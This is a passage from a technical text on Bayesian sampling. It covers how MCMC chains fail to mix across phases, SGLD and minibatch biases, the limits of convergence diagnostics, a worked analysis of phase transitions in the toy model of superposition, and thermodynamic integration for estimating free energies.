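| 0.76 | 460.9 | −430.9 | 30.0 |

The region near 0.76 has trillions of times as much posterior mass as the region near zero, but a band 0.05 wide around 0.37, between the two, has only about a billionth of the mass near zero. Bandeira and colleagues use a bound for a chain that starts from the posterior restricted to one side of such a band and takes steps too short to jump over it. The chance that the chain crosses within a given number of steps is at most that number times the ratio of the band's mass to the starting region's mass. For a chain that starts near zero here, the chance of crossing within a million steps is at most about 0.1%.

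Their main theorem concerns regression with a Gaussian prior, where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of observations N. They construct a regression model whose posterior density rises towards the true parameter from every direction, except in a small area around it. From some starting points, chains with short steps still need a number of steps exponential in N to reach the bulk of the posterior. The result also covers Langevin sampling with an accept-reject step, so adding that step doesn't remove the problem. The theorem shows that a chain can get stuck even when the posterior has only one peak. It doesn't establish how common the problem is in neural networks, because the model is built for the proof and the starting points are bad.

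### The frozen limit

At the extreme, no chain ever switches phase. Suppose that m independent chains each stay in the basin where they start, and that the initialisation procedure places a chain in B's basin with probability p. Each chain's phase indicator is then constant at 0 or 1. The pooled occupancy estimate is the number of chains that started in B divided by m, so its mean is p and its standard error is

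√(p(1 − p)/m),

however long the chains run. With 20 chains and p = 0.7, this is 0.10. An analyst who pooled 20,000 draws from each chain and treated all 400,000 as independent would report 0.0007.

More seriously, p describes the initialisation and not the posterior. If the chains start from draws from the prior, p is the prior probability of B's basin, which may hardly change with n. The estimated occupancy then stays flat even if the posterior changes phase. If the chains start from trained networks, p is the share of training runs that end in B. That share can change with n because of the optimiser, and the change in the estimates will then look like a Bayesian transition.

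Chains often freeze partway through a series of increasing sample sizes. Suppose the mean time to escape a phase is exp(0.01n) steps, where n is the sample size. It reaches 20,000 steps at n = 990, so chains run for 20,000 steps switch phases often at n = 500 and almost never at n = 1,500. Running them ten times longer raises the sample size at which they freeze by only 230. In the toy model of superposition, the sampler that Chen and colleagues used had trouble at n = 4,000.

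We can estimate a and b without letting the chains switch. Park (2026), in *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling*, confines one chain to each region. When a chain's next step would enter another region, the chain stays where it is and the algorithm records the attempted crossing. The recorded frequencies form a matrix of transition probabilities between regions, and the stationary distribution of that matrix gives the occupancies. For two phases this reduces to a/(a + b). With an accept-reject sampler, Park adds the acceptance probability of each proposed crossing to the count, which reduces the variance.

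For example, if chains run for 20,000 steps in each phase and make 20 attempts to leave A and 2 to leave B, the odds are ten to one for B. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.74 nats. Each confined chain must still explore its whole phase, including the part near the pass. If a chain makes no attempts to leave, its escape rate remains unknown. Park combines the method with tempering to deal with rare crossings.

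### Surfaces and symmetric copies

The minima of a singular model often form curves or surfaces. For example, a network that predicts uvx from an input x has two weights, u and v. If the true slope is 1, the minima are the two branches of the hyperbola uv = 1. If the true slope is 0, they are the two axes, which cross at the origin. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks with two or more layers, the set of minima is an algebraic variety (the solution set of polynomial equations) whose degeneracy differs from point to point.

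A chain can be slow to travel along such a surface even if nothing blocks it. Suppose the loss is quadratic across the surface, so the posterior concentrates in a band around it whose width shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. A sampler that uses the same step length in every direction must take steps about as short as the band is wide. A random walk with steps of length s takes about (ℓ/s)² steps to cover a distance ℓ, so the number of steps grows in proportion to n. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations multiplies it by 100. Two chains at opposite ends of one surface might then appear to be in separate phases.

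Surfaces of different dimensions can also meet. The loss z²(x² + y²) is zero on the plane z = 0 and on the line x = y = 0. A chain on the plane can move onto the line only near the origin, where the two cross, so the crossing is a narrow passage even though the loss there is zero.

Statisticians call movement between symmetric copies of a solution label switching. A chain can estimate occupancies correctly without it, as long as the chain reaches the same fraction of each phase's copies. In the earlier six-unit network, a solution that used four units had 360 arrangements and one that used five had 720. Suppose a chain starts in a four-unit arrangement and either of the two idle units can take on the fifth role. If the chain moves freely among this arrangement and the two five-unit arrangements next to it, it visits copies of the two phases in the correct one-to-two ratio, without having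 to visit the rest. If it reaches only one of the two five-unit arrangements, it underestimates the odds of the five-unit phase by a factor of two, or 0.69 nats.

Symmetry also changes escape rates, because a chain can leave through any of several equivalent passes. Berglund and Dutercq (2013) prove in *The Eyring–Kramers law for Markovian jump processes with symmetries* that the usual escape law for jump processes then needs a correction factor. They compute it from the stabilisers, the symmetries that leave a given minimum in place. In the four-unit arrangement, swapping the two idle units is one such symmetry, and it maps one of the two exits onto the other.

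### Langevin steps and minibatches

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a common sampler for large networks. It updates the parameter by

w_{t+1} = w_t + (ε/2) ĝ(w_t) + √ε η_t,

where ε is now the step size, η_t is standard Gaussian noise and ĝ estimates the gradient of the log posterior. The estimate uses a minibatch, a small random subset of the data, and scales its gradient up to the full dataset. Standard SGLD has no accept-reject step, so it samples from a somewhat different distribution than the posterior even when it mixes well.

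Part of the bias comes from the step size. Suppose the loss near a minimum is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, the gradient is exact and the prior is flat. Each update multiplies w by 1 − εnh/2 and adds noise. The resulting variance is the correct value, 1/(nh), divided by 1 − εnh/4. If εnh exceeds 4, the updates are unstable and no stationary distribution exists.

A step size that suits one phase can therefore be useless in another. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the variance in a phase with curvature 1 is only 2.6% too large, and the chain's position within the phase decorrelates in about 20 steps. In a phase with curvature 100, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by −4, so the chain leaves at once, and the analyst would estimate an occupancy near zero whatever the phase's true mass. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 brings the variance error in the sharper phase down to 2.6%,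 but the chain then takes about 2,000 steps to decorrelate in the flatter phase. Degenerate minima have no single curvature to guide the choice of step size, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers behave differently at more and less degenerate minima of the same network.

Minibatches add noise to the chain. If the gradient for one example has standard deviation σ and each minibatch has k examples, the extra variance per step is εn²σ²/(4k) times the variance of the deliberate noise. With n = 10,000, k = 100, σ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this ratio is 2.5. The total noise variance is then 3.5 times what it should be, roughly equivalent to an inverse temperature of 0.29. The chain samples as though there were about 2,900 observations. If a transition occurred at n = 5,000, the analyst could therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier phase still dominates at n = 10,000. No single temperature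 correction works in general, because gradient noise varies between phases and between directions within a phase.

Smaller steps reduce both biases, but the chain then moves more slowly. The other difficulty, mentioned earlier, is that existing convergence proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe two forms of this limit. Some proofs assume that the gradient of the log posterior is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Others require a function V with bounded second derivatives such that the squared gradient is at most a constant times V. Under either assumption the gradient can grow no faster than linearly, in the second case because V can grow no faster than quadratically.

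Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that, with probability one, the squared-error regression loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. For two layers the degree is four, so the gradient grows like the cube of the distance along some directions. They also cite an earlier theorem that Langevin updates with exact gradients and no accept-reject step diverge if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

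This can happen even with a single weight w whose loss is w⁴. Ignoring noise and the prior, each update multiplies w by 1 − 2εnw². With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.00001, the updates pull w towards zero when |w| is below 10, but from w = 20 the next values are −140 and about 55,000. A chain that starts near the minimum is very unlikely to get that far in an ordinary run, but given unlimited time, the Gaussian noise will eventually carry it there.

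The argument shows that the existing guarantees don't apply to these networks, but some finite runs may still give good samples. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that SGLD can recover information about the neighbourhood of a minimum.

### What R̂ and ESS can detect

R̂ compares several chains. Let W be the average variance within the chains and V the variance of the chain means. For long runs,

R̂ ≈ √(1 + V/W).

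If every chain has explored the same distribution, V is small and R̂ is close to 1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* recommends treating values above 1.01 as a warning. Suppose two chains are stuck in a phase where an order parameter averages 4, and two in a phase where it averages 5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each phase. Then V is 0.33, W is 0.04 and R̂ is about 3, far above the warning threshold.

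R̂ can miss a split between phases when it is computed for the loss. Near a minimum with learning coefficient λ, the total loss nL_n exceeds its minimum by about λ on average, with a standard deviation of about √λ. If two phases have the same lowest loss and learning coefficients of 50 and 52, their average total losses differ by 2, while the standard deviation within each is about 7. With two chains stuck in each phase, R̂ for the loss is about 1.01, which is easy to overlook. R̂ should therefore be computed for an order parameter that separates the phases. Raw weights are unsuitable because chains in different orderings of the hidden units would give large R̂ values even if their occupancy estimates were correct.

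ESS detects slow movement within the region that the chains visit. If all the chains miss the same phase, neither ESS nor R̂ can detect the omission. *Tuning Tempered Transitions* (Behrens, Friel and Hurn, 2018) studies a simplified version of the witch's hat distribution that makes this easy to demonstrate. Its density on the interval from 0 to 1 is constant except in the first 0.0001, where it is 9,501 times higher. That peak contains 49% of the probability.

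Four chains of 1,000 steps each start from random points. At each step, the sampler proposes a uniform random point and applies the usual accept-reject rule. Outside the peak, it accepts every proposal, so the draws there are independent. The probability of entering the peak is 0.0001 per step, so there is a 67% chance that all four chains miss it. When that happens, the ESS is about 4,000 and R̂ is very close to 1. The estimated mean is about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.005, but the true mean is 0.26.

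In the same example, the chains can miss a phase transition. Suppose the loss is 0.01 lower in the narrow region than elsewhere, so the density there is exp(0.01n) times higher. The transition occurs at n = 921, where the two regions have equal mass, and by n = 2,000 the narrow region holds 99.998% of the posterior. But the chance of entering that region is still 0.0001 per step, because it depends only on the region's width. At every sample size, all four runs of 1,000 steps miss the narrow region two times out of three, and when they do, the diagnostics show no problem on either side of the transition.

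Running more chains helps only if some of them start where they can reach the missing phase. If 5% of random starting points lead to that phase, four chains all miss it 81% of the time, and it takes 59 chains to bring that chance below 5%.

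## A full example: the toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition is small enough that researchers can predict a Bayesian phase transition from theory and then look for it by counting posterior samples. Chen and colleagues did this in an October 2023 preprint. The transition appeared close to where they had predicted it at moderate sample sizes, but their sampler failed at a larger one.

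### The model and its polygon phases

Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. The toy model, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here it squeezes six features into two dimensions:

f(x, w) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, so each feature has its own vector in the plane. With the six biases in b, the model has 18 parameters. To generate an observation, Chen and colleagues pick one of the six features at random, set it to a value μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the others to zero.

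When feature i has the value μ, output j equals ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_j). Features whose arrows point in similar directions therefore interfere, meaning that activating one also produces output for the other. A negative bias removes weak interference but also shrinks the correct output.

Chen and colleagues prove that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, and three matter most for the transition. In the 6-gon, the six arrows form a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon, and the sixth feature has a short or zero arrow and a negative bias, so its output is always zero. The 5+-gon has the same pentagon, but the sixth arrow has zero length and the sixth bias is 1/12. The network then always outputs 1/12 for that feature, which is the feature's average value because it is active one time in six and averages one half when active.

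| Phase | Arrow length | Bias of polygon features | Loss | λ | Half squared parameter length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| 5+-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

The 5-gon reconstructs its five features better than the 6-gon does, with an average squared error of 0.016 compared with 0.048, but its error on the neglected feature averages 0.333.

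For these three phases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 such directions and λ is 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and the sixth bias can also vary a little without changing the loss, so 14 directions remain and λ is 7. At the 5+-gon, varying those three parameters does raise the loss, so λ is again 8.5.

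### The predicted crossing

From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the loss changes by ΔL = −0.02055 and the learning coefficient by Δλ = 1.5. For the constant, Chen and colleagues use only the prior term in the table's last column, so Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535. The critical sample size solves

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

and the nearest integer is 601. Without the constant, the crossing would be at about 445.

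At n = 601, the free-energy difference falls by 0.0181 nats per observation. The straight-line formula therefore gives 255 observations between 10:1 odds for the 5-gon and 10:1 odds for the 6-gon. Solving for the two points exactly gives n = 471 and n = 727.

The 5+-gon should never have the highest occupancy. It has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so only its smaller prior term favours it over the 6-gon, and the difference in loss outweighs that advantage beyond about n = 200. At that sample size, the simpler 5-gon has far more posterior mass than either.

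To draw all the predicted occupancy curves, Chen and colleagues computed exp(−F) for the 4-gon, the 4+-gon, the 5-gon, the 5+-gon and the 6-gon and divided each by the total. They had exact learning coefficients for the last three but had to estimate those of the 4-gons by sampling, because the 4-gons lie where several formulas for the loss meet and the loss is not analytic there.

### Sampling and labelling

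For each sample size, Chen and colleagues generated 10 datasets and ran six randomly initialised chains of the No-U-Turn Sampler on each, with a standard normal prior on all 18 parameters. They discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain as burn-in and kept every tenth state from the next 5,000, which left 3,000 samples per dataset. They reported the average occupancy over the datasets with its standard error.

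Each sample was labelled by the number of corners of the convex hull of the arrow tips (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) and the number of positive biases. A sample with five corners and no positive bias belongs to the 5-gon phase, and one with five corners and one positive bias belongs to the 5+-gon phase. Neither count changes when the arrows rotate or the features swap places, so the labels respect the model's symmetries. Samples that fit no listed phase were labelled "other".

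The rule describes known critical points, but a sample with five corners may not lie near a regular pentagon. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the labels with t-SNE, a method that draws a two-dimensional map in which similar items tend to sit close together. They measured the distance between two samples in two parts. The first part counts the features whose biases differ in sign. The second part compares the arrows. It rotates each set so that one arrow lies along the horizontal axis, lists the arrows counter-clockwise, and takes the smallest difference over all choices of that arrow. They then looked at several samples from each cluster on the map.

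As written, the distance depends on the order of the features when it compares biases, but not when it compares arrows. Two 5+-gons that neglect different features are therefore at least 2 apart and may form separate clusters. This affects only the map, because the occupancies come from the corner and bias counts.

### The observed switch

The 5-gon had the highest occupancy below about 600 observations and the 6-gon above about 700. The t-SNE maps at n = 500 and n = 700 confirmed the switch. At n = 1,000, the largest cluster consisted of 6-gons whose biases were near their predicted value. A smaller cluster held 5-gons, including some with a clearly visible sixth arrow. Chen and colleagues still counted these as 5-gons because the sixth bias was negative enough to keep that feature off. A few 5+-gons also appeared.

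For sample sizes above 400, the samples they inspected lay close to known critical points, and the "other" class was too small to affect the comparison. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the curves between 100 and 400. At those sizes, 4-gon variants with large negative biases begin to make up a noticeable share of the posterior, and unknown phases with high loss may do so too. More samples also fall near a boundary or barely resemble the polygon they are labelled as.

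They repeated the experiment with four and five features. With four features, a 4-gon reconstructs every input perfectly, and they predicted it would dominate at every sample size. The posterior samples matched this prediction, so the procedure did not detect a transition where the theory predicted none.

With five features, the predicted and sampled curves both show the 5-gon replacing the 4-gon as the dominant phase, and the 4+-gon never dominates. This is a looser numerical test because Chen and colleagues list four possible learning coefficients (λ) for the 4-gon, from 4 to 5.5. From the 4-gon to the 5-gon, the loss falls from 0.06667 to 0.01583 and λ rises to 7, so with their prior terms the crossing could be at any sample size from about 186 to 383.

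### Trace plots and the failure at 4,000 observations

Chen and colleagues checked the chains with two plots. The loss trace shows the theoretical loss of each sample in the order the chain visited them. A chain that stays in a very narrow band of loss may be stuck. The phase trace shows the same points coloured by phase. Every chain should visit the phases that the other chains found, so a chain with only one colour is suspect when others have several.

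The loss band normally narrows as the sample size n grows. In a phase with λ = 8.5, the loss of typical samples has a standard deviation of about √8.5/n, which is 0.003 at n = 1,000 and 0.0007 at n = 4,000. Even at n = 1,000, the band is much narrower than the gap of 0.021 between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, so a switch between them should be visible in the loss trace too.

Both plots showed no obvious problems in the runs used for the occupancy curves. In the example at n = 1,000, the 6-gon dominated, but every chain also visited other phases.

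At n = 4,000 the sampler failed. Most chains started in the 5+-gon phase and rarely left it, and only one of them found the 6-gon. Another chain's samples stayed in a very narrow band of loss for many iterations. As in the frozen limit, the share of 6-gon samples depended mostly on how many chains had started in the 6-gon phase, and one chain produced most of those samples.

The free energy formula shows how wrong the counts were. Between the 5+-gon and the 6-gon, the logarithmic terms cancel, so the difference at n = 4,000 is

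4,000 × (−0.01361) + 2.75 = −51.7 nats.

The odds for the 6-gon are therefore about e^52 to 1, so a properly mixed chain would essentially never visit the 5+-gon. Extending the occupancy curves to this sample size without looking at the traces would have made the 6-gon appear to lose its dominance again.

The loss function suggests why the trapped chains were in the 5+-gon rather than the 5-gon. When the sixth arrow has zero length, the loss falls continuously as the sixth bias rises from just below zero to 1/12, so no barrier separates the 5-gon from the 5+-gon. By the formula, the 5+-gon also overtakes the 5-gon at about n = 1,590 and leads by 15 nats at n = 4,000. A chain that can move between the two pentagon phases but can't reach the 6-gon would end up in the 5+-gon. Its samples would show the correct balance between the two pentagons while missing nearly all of the posterior.

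### How much the agreement proves

The observed switch between 600 and 700 observations is close to the predicted 601, but the predicted crossing depends on the constant Δc, which Chen and colleagues knew only in part. An error of one nat in Δc moves the crossing by about 55 observations. The width near a given crossing is a stronger test of the formula because it depends only on ΔL and Δλ, which are known exactly from the theory.

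At least three terms are missing from the constant, including half the log-determinant of the curvature at each polygon and the number of symmetric copies. Counting each cyclic order of the arrows as one copy, the 6-gon has 120 copies, and the 5-gon has 144 because it can leave out any one of the six features. The difference in copies adds 0.18 nats to Δc and delays the crossing by only about 10 observations.

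The third is larger. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and sixth bias can vary over a region without changing the loss, but the prior term in the table uses the density at a single point. A calculation from the model's formulas gives that region a prior probability of only a few per cent, though the exact figure depends on how much extra loss the posterior allows at the region's edge. Correcting for this raises the 5-gon's free energy by roughly 3 nats near n = 600, which would move the crossing about 170 observations earlier.

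The crossing also varies between datasets, and a prediction from the average loss omits this variation. On a single random observation, the 6-gon's squared error is lower than that of a 5-gon neglecting one particular feature by 0.02055 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.17. This spread is large because most of the 6-gon's advantage comes from the one observation in six that involves the neglected feature. Over 601 observations, the total difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 nats, which corresponds to about 230 observations in the location of the crossing.

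The 5-gon phase reduces this variation because it includes all six choices of neglected feature. In any dataset, some feature appears less often or with smaller values than the others, and the posterior puts more weight on pentagons that neglect it. At n = 600, this lowers the 5-gon's free energy by about 4 nats compared with a calculation from the average loss, and leaves a standard deviation between datasets of about 2.6 nats. The 4 nats roughly offset the 3 nats from the region of free parameters. The match with 601 therefore depends partly on errors of several nats cancelling, and the curvature term could still shift it.

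With this variation, the averaged occupancy takes roughly 470 observations, rather than 256, to go from 10:1 to 1:10. Even if every chain mixes perfectly, averaging over ten datasets leaves a standard error of about 0.11 in the occupancy near the crossing. This is equivalent to an error of nearly 50 observations in the crossing's location.

The sampled phases at n = 1,000 are consistent with this account. The formula gives the 5-gon 0.06% of the posterior mass, or about two samples in 3,000, but in the example that Chen and colleagues plot, all six chains visited phases other than the 6-gon. If the free-energy difference for that dataset was a few nats smaller than average, that would explain the extra visits without any fault in the sampler.

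Averaging the log odds instead of the occupancies would avoid the widening, because the slope of the averaged log odds is the average of the runs' slopes. This works only near the crossing, because each run must visit both phases often enough to give finite odds.

### A factor of one half

The paper's likelihood and loss don't match. Chen and colleagues define the model's density as proportional to

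exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²)

and state that they sampled from the posterior with this likelihood. The loss values in their prediction, however, are averages of ‖x − f(x, w)‖², without the one half. In a regular optimisation problem the factor would make no difference, because it does not move the minimum. In the free energy it multiplies the loss term but leaves the λ log n term unchanged, so it moves the crossing.

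Taking the stated likelihood literally halves ΔL to −0.010275. With the same Δλ and Δc, the critical sample size becomes about 1,317 and the width about 505. The table compares the 6-gon's predicted share when only the 5-gon and 6-gon are considered.

| Sample size | 6-gon share, loss without the half | 6-gon share, loss with the half |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 700 | 86% | 0.5% |
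| 1,000 | 99.9% | 6% |
| 1,317 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The samples switched between n = 600 and n = 700, and the 6-gon dominated at n = 1,000, which fits the column without the factor of 1/2. The simplest explanation is that the sampling code also left out this factor, but the paper does not say so, and the constants missing from the formula could also explain the result. With the factor included, the formula favours the 5-gon by 5.8 nats at n = 650, so the missing terms would have to favour the 6-gon by the same amount. The terms for the region of free parameters and the choice of neglected feature partly cancel, and together they account for only a small part of the 5.8 nats. The curvature term would have to provide most of the rest.

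We can't tell from the width of averaged curves whether the factor of one half is present. Without the factor, averaging over datasets gives a width of roughly 470, close to the 505 expected for a single dataset with it. The slope of the averaged log odds would separate the two cases better, since it is about twice as steep without the factor.

The conclusion about the run at n = 4,000 is the same either way. With the half, the 6-gon's advantage over the 5+-gon falls from 52 nats to 24, which still gives odds of tens of billions to one.

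### Later work on the same model

Later studies have mostly trained the toy model by gradient descent rather than sampling its posterior. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 copies and tested whether the time between training transitions depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The sign of the fitted line's slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) maps phases of trained models across different settings, but locating the critical point precisely is outside its scope.

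Neubauer and Assis write that they reproduced the results of the 2023 paper before extending them. Their write-up covers 4,000 training runs with six features and two hidden dimensions, at ten levels of sparsity, but it gives no posterior occupancies, so it doesn't provide a second measurement of the crossing between 600 and 700. They found that training runs started from noisy 4-gons rarely reached a hexagon, even at sparsity levels where the hexagon was the best solution.

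Neubauer and Assis also report that the best hexagon in their experiments has arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, unlike the 6-gon in the 2023 paper. Chen told them that the paper had not classified this hexagon because the loss is not analytic there. However, Neubauer and Assis set each active feature to 1, which lets their hexagon reconstruct a single active feature perfectly. When the feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the 2023 paper, the hexagon's loss is 0.083. This is higher than the 5-gon's loss, so the hexagon is not a better solution missing from the 2023 prediction.

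## Computing free energies by thermodynamic integration

In the toy model at 4,000 observations, most chains never reached the hexagon, so counting visits favoured the wrong phase. The analyst can instead run separate chains that each stay in one phase, estimate the two local free energies, and compare the phases by subtracting one from the other.

The estimates have to be accurate, because an error of 2.3 nats in the free energy difference changes the odds tenfold. At n = 4,000, the total loss nL at the 5-gon is 275 nats, so an error of that size is less than 1% of the total loss.

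### An integral over temperature

The free energy can be estimated from ordinary posterior samples alone, because 1/Z equals the posterior average of exp(nL_n) when the prior has total mass one. Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier (2018), in *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration*, point out that the exponent is typically a two- or three-digit number, which makes the estimate extremely variable. Points with unusually high loss dominate the average, but a chain hardly ever visits them.

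Thermodynamic integration needs only averages of the loss itself, but at a series of inverse temperatures β. Define

Z(β) = ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw and F(β) = −log Z(β).

Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of nL_n:

F′(β) = (1/Z(β)) ∫ nL_n(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw = E_β[nL_n],

where E_β is the average over the tempered posterior. At β = 0 only the prior remains, so F(0) = 0. At β = 1, F(β) is the free energy. Integrating the derivative therefore gives

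F = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ.

For a single phase, both the integral and the average cover only the region W_α. The starting value is then minus the log of the region's prior mass, φ(W_α), and

F_α = −log φ(W_α) + ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n | W_α] dβ.

A second differentiation gives F″(β) = −Var_β(nL_n), so the average loss always falls as β rises.

### Why the integral contains λ log n

Let T = n(L_n − L_α) be the total loss in excess of the phase's minimum. The volume of parameters with excess loss below ε scales like ε^λ, so the prior density of T is proportional to T^(λ−1) when T is small compared with n. Tempering multiplies this density by exp(−βT). The result is a gamma distribution with mean λ/β and variance λ/β². The integrand is therefore approximately

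nL_α + λ/β

once β is well above 1/n. At smaller β the data barely constrain the parameters, and the integrand levels off at its average under the prior, which is of order n. That range has a width of about 1/n, so it contributes only a constant to the excess. The rest contributes λ times the integral of 1/β from 1/n to 1, which is λ log n.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proves this for β proportional to 1/log n, with a random correction of at most about √(λ/2β). *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) gives the corresponding expansion at a fixed β, where the correction stays bounded as n grows. Since 1/√β has a finite integral from 0 to 1, these corrections change the constant in the free energy but not the λ log n term.

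A simulation in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) supports the formula at small sample sizes. Drton and Plummer fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to datasets of 50 to 100 observations and computed each free energy from ten million prior draws. The free energy, measured relative to the true distribution's total loss, grew by 1.49 per unit of log n when the data came from two components (theoretical λ = 1.5) and by 0.81 when the data came from one normal distribution (theoretical λ = 0.75).

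### Placing the temperatures

An invented phase with an exact answer shows how much the choice of temperatures matters. The phase has 17 parameters, a standard normal prior and an excess loss of half the squared length of w, so λ = 8.5. The average excess total loss is 8.5n/(1 + nβ), and its integral over β from 0 to 1 is 8.5 log(1 + n). At n = 1,000, the integrand falls from 8,500 at β = 0 to 8.5 at β = 1, and the integral is 58.7 nats, half of which comes from β below 0.031.

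The usual numerical method is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines. Because the curve λ/β is convex, the lines lie above it and the estimate is too high. Grzegorczyk and colleagues describe a widely used remedy, placing the temperatures at β_k = (k/K)^5 for k = 0, …, K. With K = 10, half of the intervals lie below about β = 0.031.

Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, also recommend a correction that subtracts (β_k − β_{k−1})²(V_{k−1} − V_k)/12 for each interval, where V_k is the variance of the total loss at β_k. This requires no extra sampling. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the invented phase, assuming perfect averages at every temperature.

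| Temperatures | Intervals | Estimate in nats | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 10 | 449.3 | +390.6 |
| Fifth powers | 10 | 67.0 | +8.2 |
| Fifth powers, with variance correction | 10 | 56.9 | −1.8 |
| Fifth powers | 40 | 59.2 | +0.5 |

The error in this example is proportional to the learning coefficient λ, so much of it cancels in the free energy difference between two phases with similar λ if the analyst uses the same temperatures for both. If λ differs by 1.5, the remaining error is about 1.5 nats with ten fifth-power intervals and 0.09 nats with 40.

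Sampling noise adds to this. With 40 intervals and an ESS of 100 for the loss at each temperature, the standard error is about 0.36 nats for the free energy of one phase, or 0.5 nats for the free energy difference between two such phases. *Parallel Tempering via Simulated Tempering Without Normalizing Constants* (Stojkova and Campbell, 2019) avoids choosing a grid by letting one chain move through a continuous range of temperatures.

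### Stepping stones and direct paths

Stepping-stone sampling replaces the integral by a product of ratios. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras (2013), in *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison*, review the method and trace it to two papers from 2011. Each ratio compares neighbouring temperatures,

Z(β_{k+1}) / Z(β_k) = E_{β_k}[exp(−(β_{k+1} − β_k) nL_n)],

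and minus the sum of their logarithms is the free energy. The identity is exact for steps of any size, so there is no trapezoid error, but large steps bring back the problem of averaging exponentials.

In the invented phase, the noise depends on the factor r by which β + 1/n grows in a step. The variance of one draw divided by the squared mean is (r²/(2r − 1))^λ − 1. This ratio is 10.5 for r = 2 and about 1.35 million for r = 10. At n = 1,000, ten doublings cover the whole path, and 1,000 independent draws at each give a standard error of about 0.3 nats. One tenfold step would need millions of draws.

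Grzegorczyk and colleagues connect two posteriors by a direct path instead of computing each from the prior. The density at position t on the path is proportional to the product of the first model's likelihood to the power 1 − t, the second's to the power t, and a joint prior. Integrating the average log likelihood ratio over t gives the log of the evidence ratio. The path never passes through the prior alone, where estimates vary most, and in their tests the variance was significantly lower than with standard thermodynamic integration. They also took one draw at each of very many values of t, which nearly eliminates the grid error but lets the chain lag slightly behind the changing distribution.

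Two phases of one model occupy separate regions of parameter space, so the product of their restricted densities is zero everywhere. One solution is to write each parameter as its displacement u from the centre of its phase, which makes both densities functions of u. The two regions must then have the same shape in u, or the analyst must correct for the mass outside their overlap.

On a direct path, the average log ratio can also change steeply near one end. Three directions that are flat at the 5-gon raise the loss at the 6-gon. On a path from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, these directions contribute about 1.5/t to the average log ratio, so the integration points must be closer together near the 5-gon end.

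### Keeping the calculation inside one phase

The simplest way to confine the calculation to W_α is to set the prior to zero outside it. An accept-reject sampler then rejects every proposed step out of W_α and counts the current state again.

The analyst must also estimate the region's prior mass φ(W_α), for example by drawing from the prior and counting the draws that land in the region. In the toy model, both the 5-gon and 6-gon regions require all six biases to be negative or zero, which has probability 1/64 under the prior. Requiring a particular number of corners lowers the probability further. If too few draws land in the region for a reliable estimate, a second series of distributions can narrow the prior to the region in steps.

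Another option is to start from a local reference distribution instead of the prior. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras show that thermodynamic integration works between any two suitable unnormalised densities q_0 and q_1. With q_t proportional to q_0^(1−t) q_1^t,

log(Z_1/Z_0) = ∫₀¹ E_t[log(q_1/q_0)] dt.

If q_0 is a normal density centred on the phase, its total mass is known exactly. The other endpoint, q_1, is the posterior density restricted to W_α. In the invented phase, if q_0 has twice the posterior variance, the average log ratio changes by only 4.25 nats along the whole path. Ten equal intervals then give an error of about 0.005 nats, compared with 390 nats when the path starts from the prior.

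The reference must cover the whole phase. A narrow normal density around one hexagon would miss most of the circle of rotated hexagons, and the chain might not have time to spread around the circle as t increases. If the calculation covers only one of g separate, equivalent copies, log g must be subtracted from its free energy. The reference must also fade out completely by t = 1. If a Gaussian restraint remains, the calculation measures the mass of the restrained distribution, which is smaller than that of the phase.

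Without a wall, samples can leak out of the phase. Suppose that a chain mixes freely between A and the other phases at every β below some value b, but stays in A above it. Below b, the chain measures the average loss of the whole tempered posterior. The resulting estimate of F_A is wrong by log p_A(b), where p_A(b) is the occupancy of A at that temperature. If the same happens to the calculation for B, the estimated difference is

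ΔF(1) − ΔF(b),

rather than ΔF(1), the true difference at β = 1. The calculation has left out the whole difference that existed at the leak temperature.

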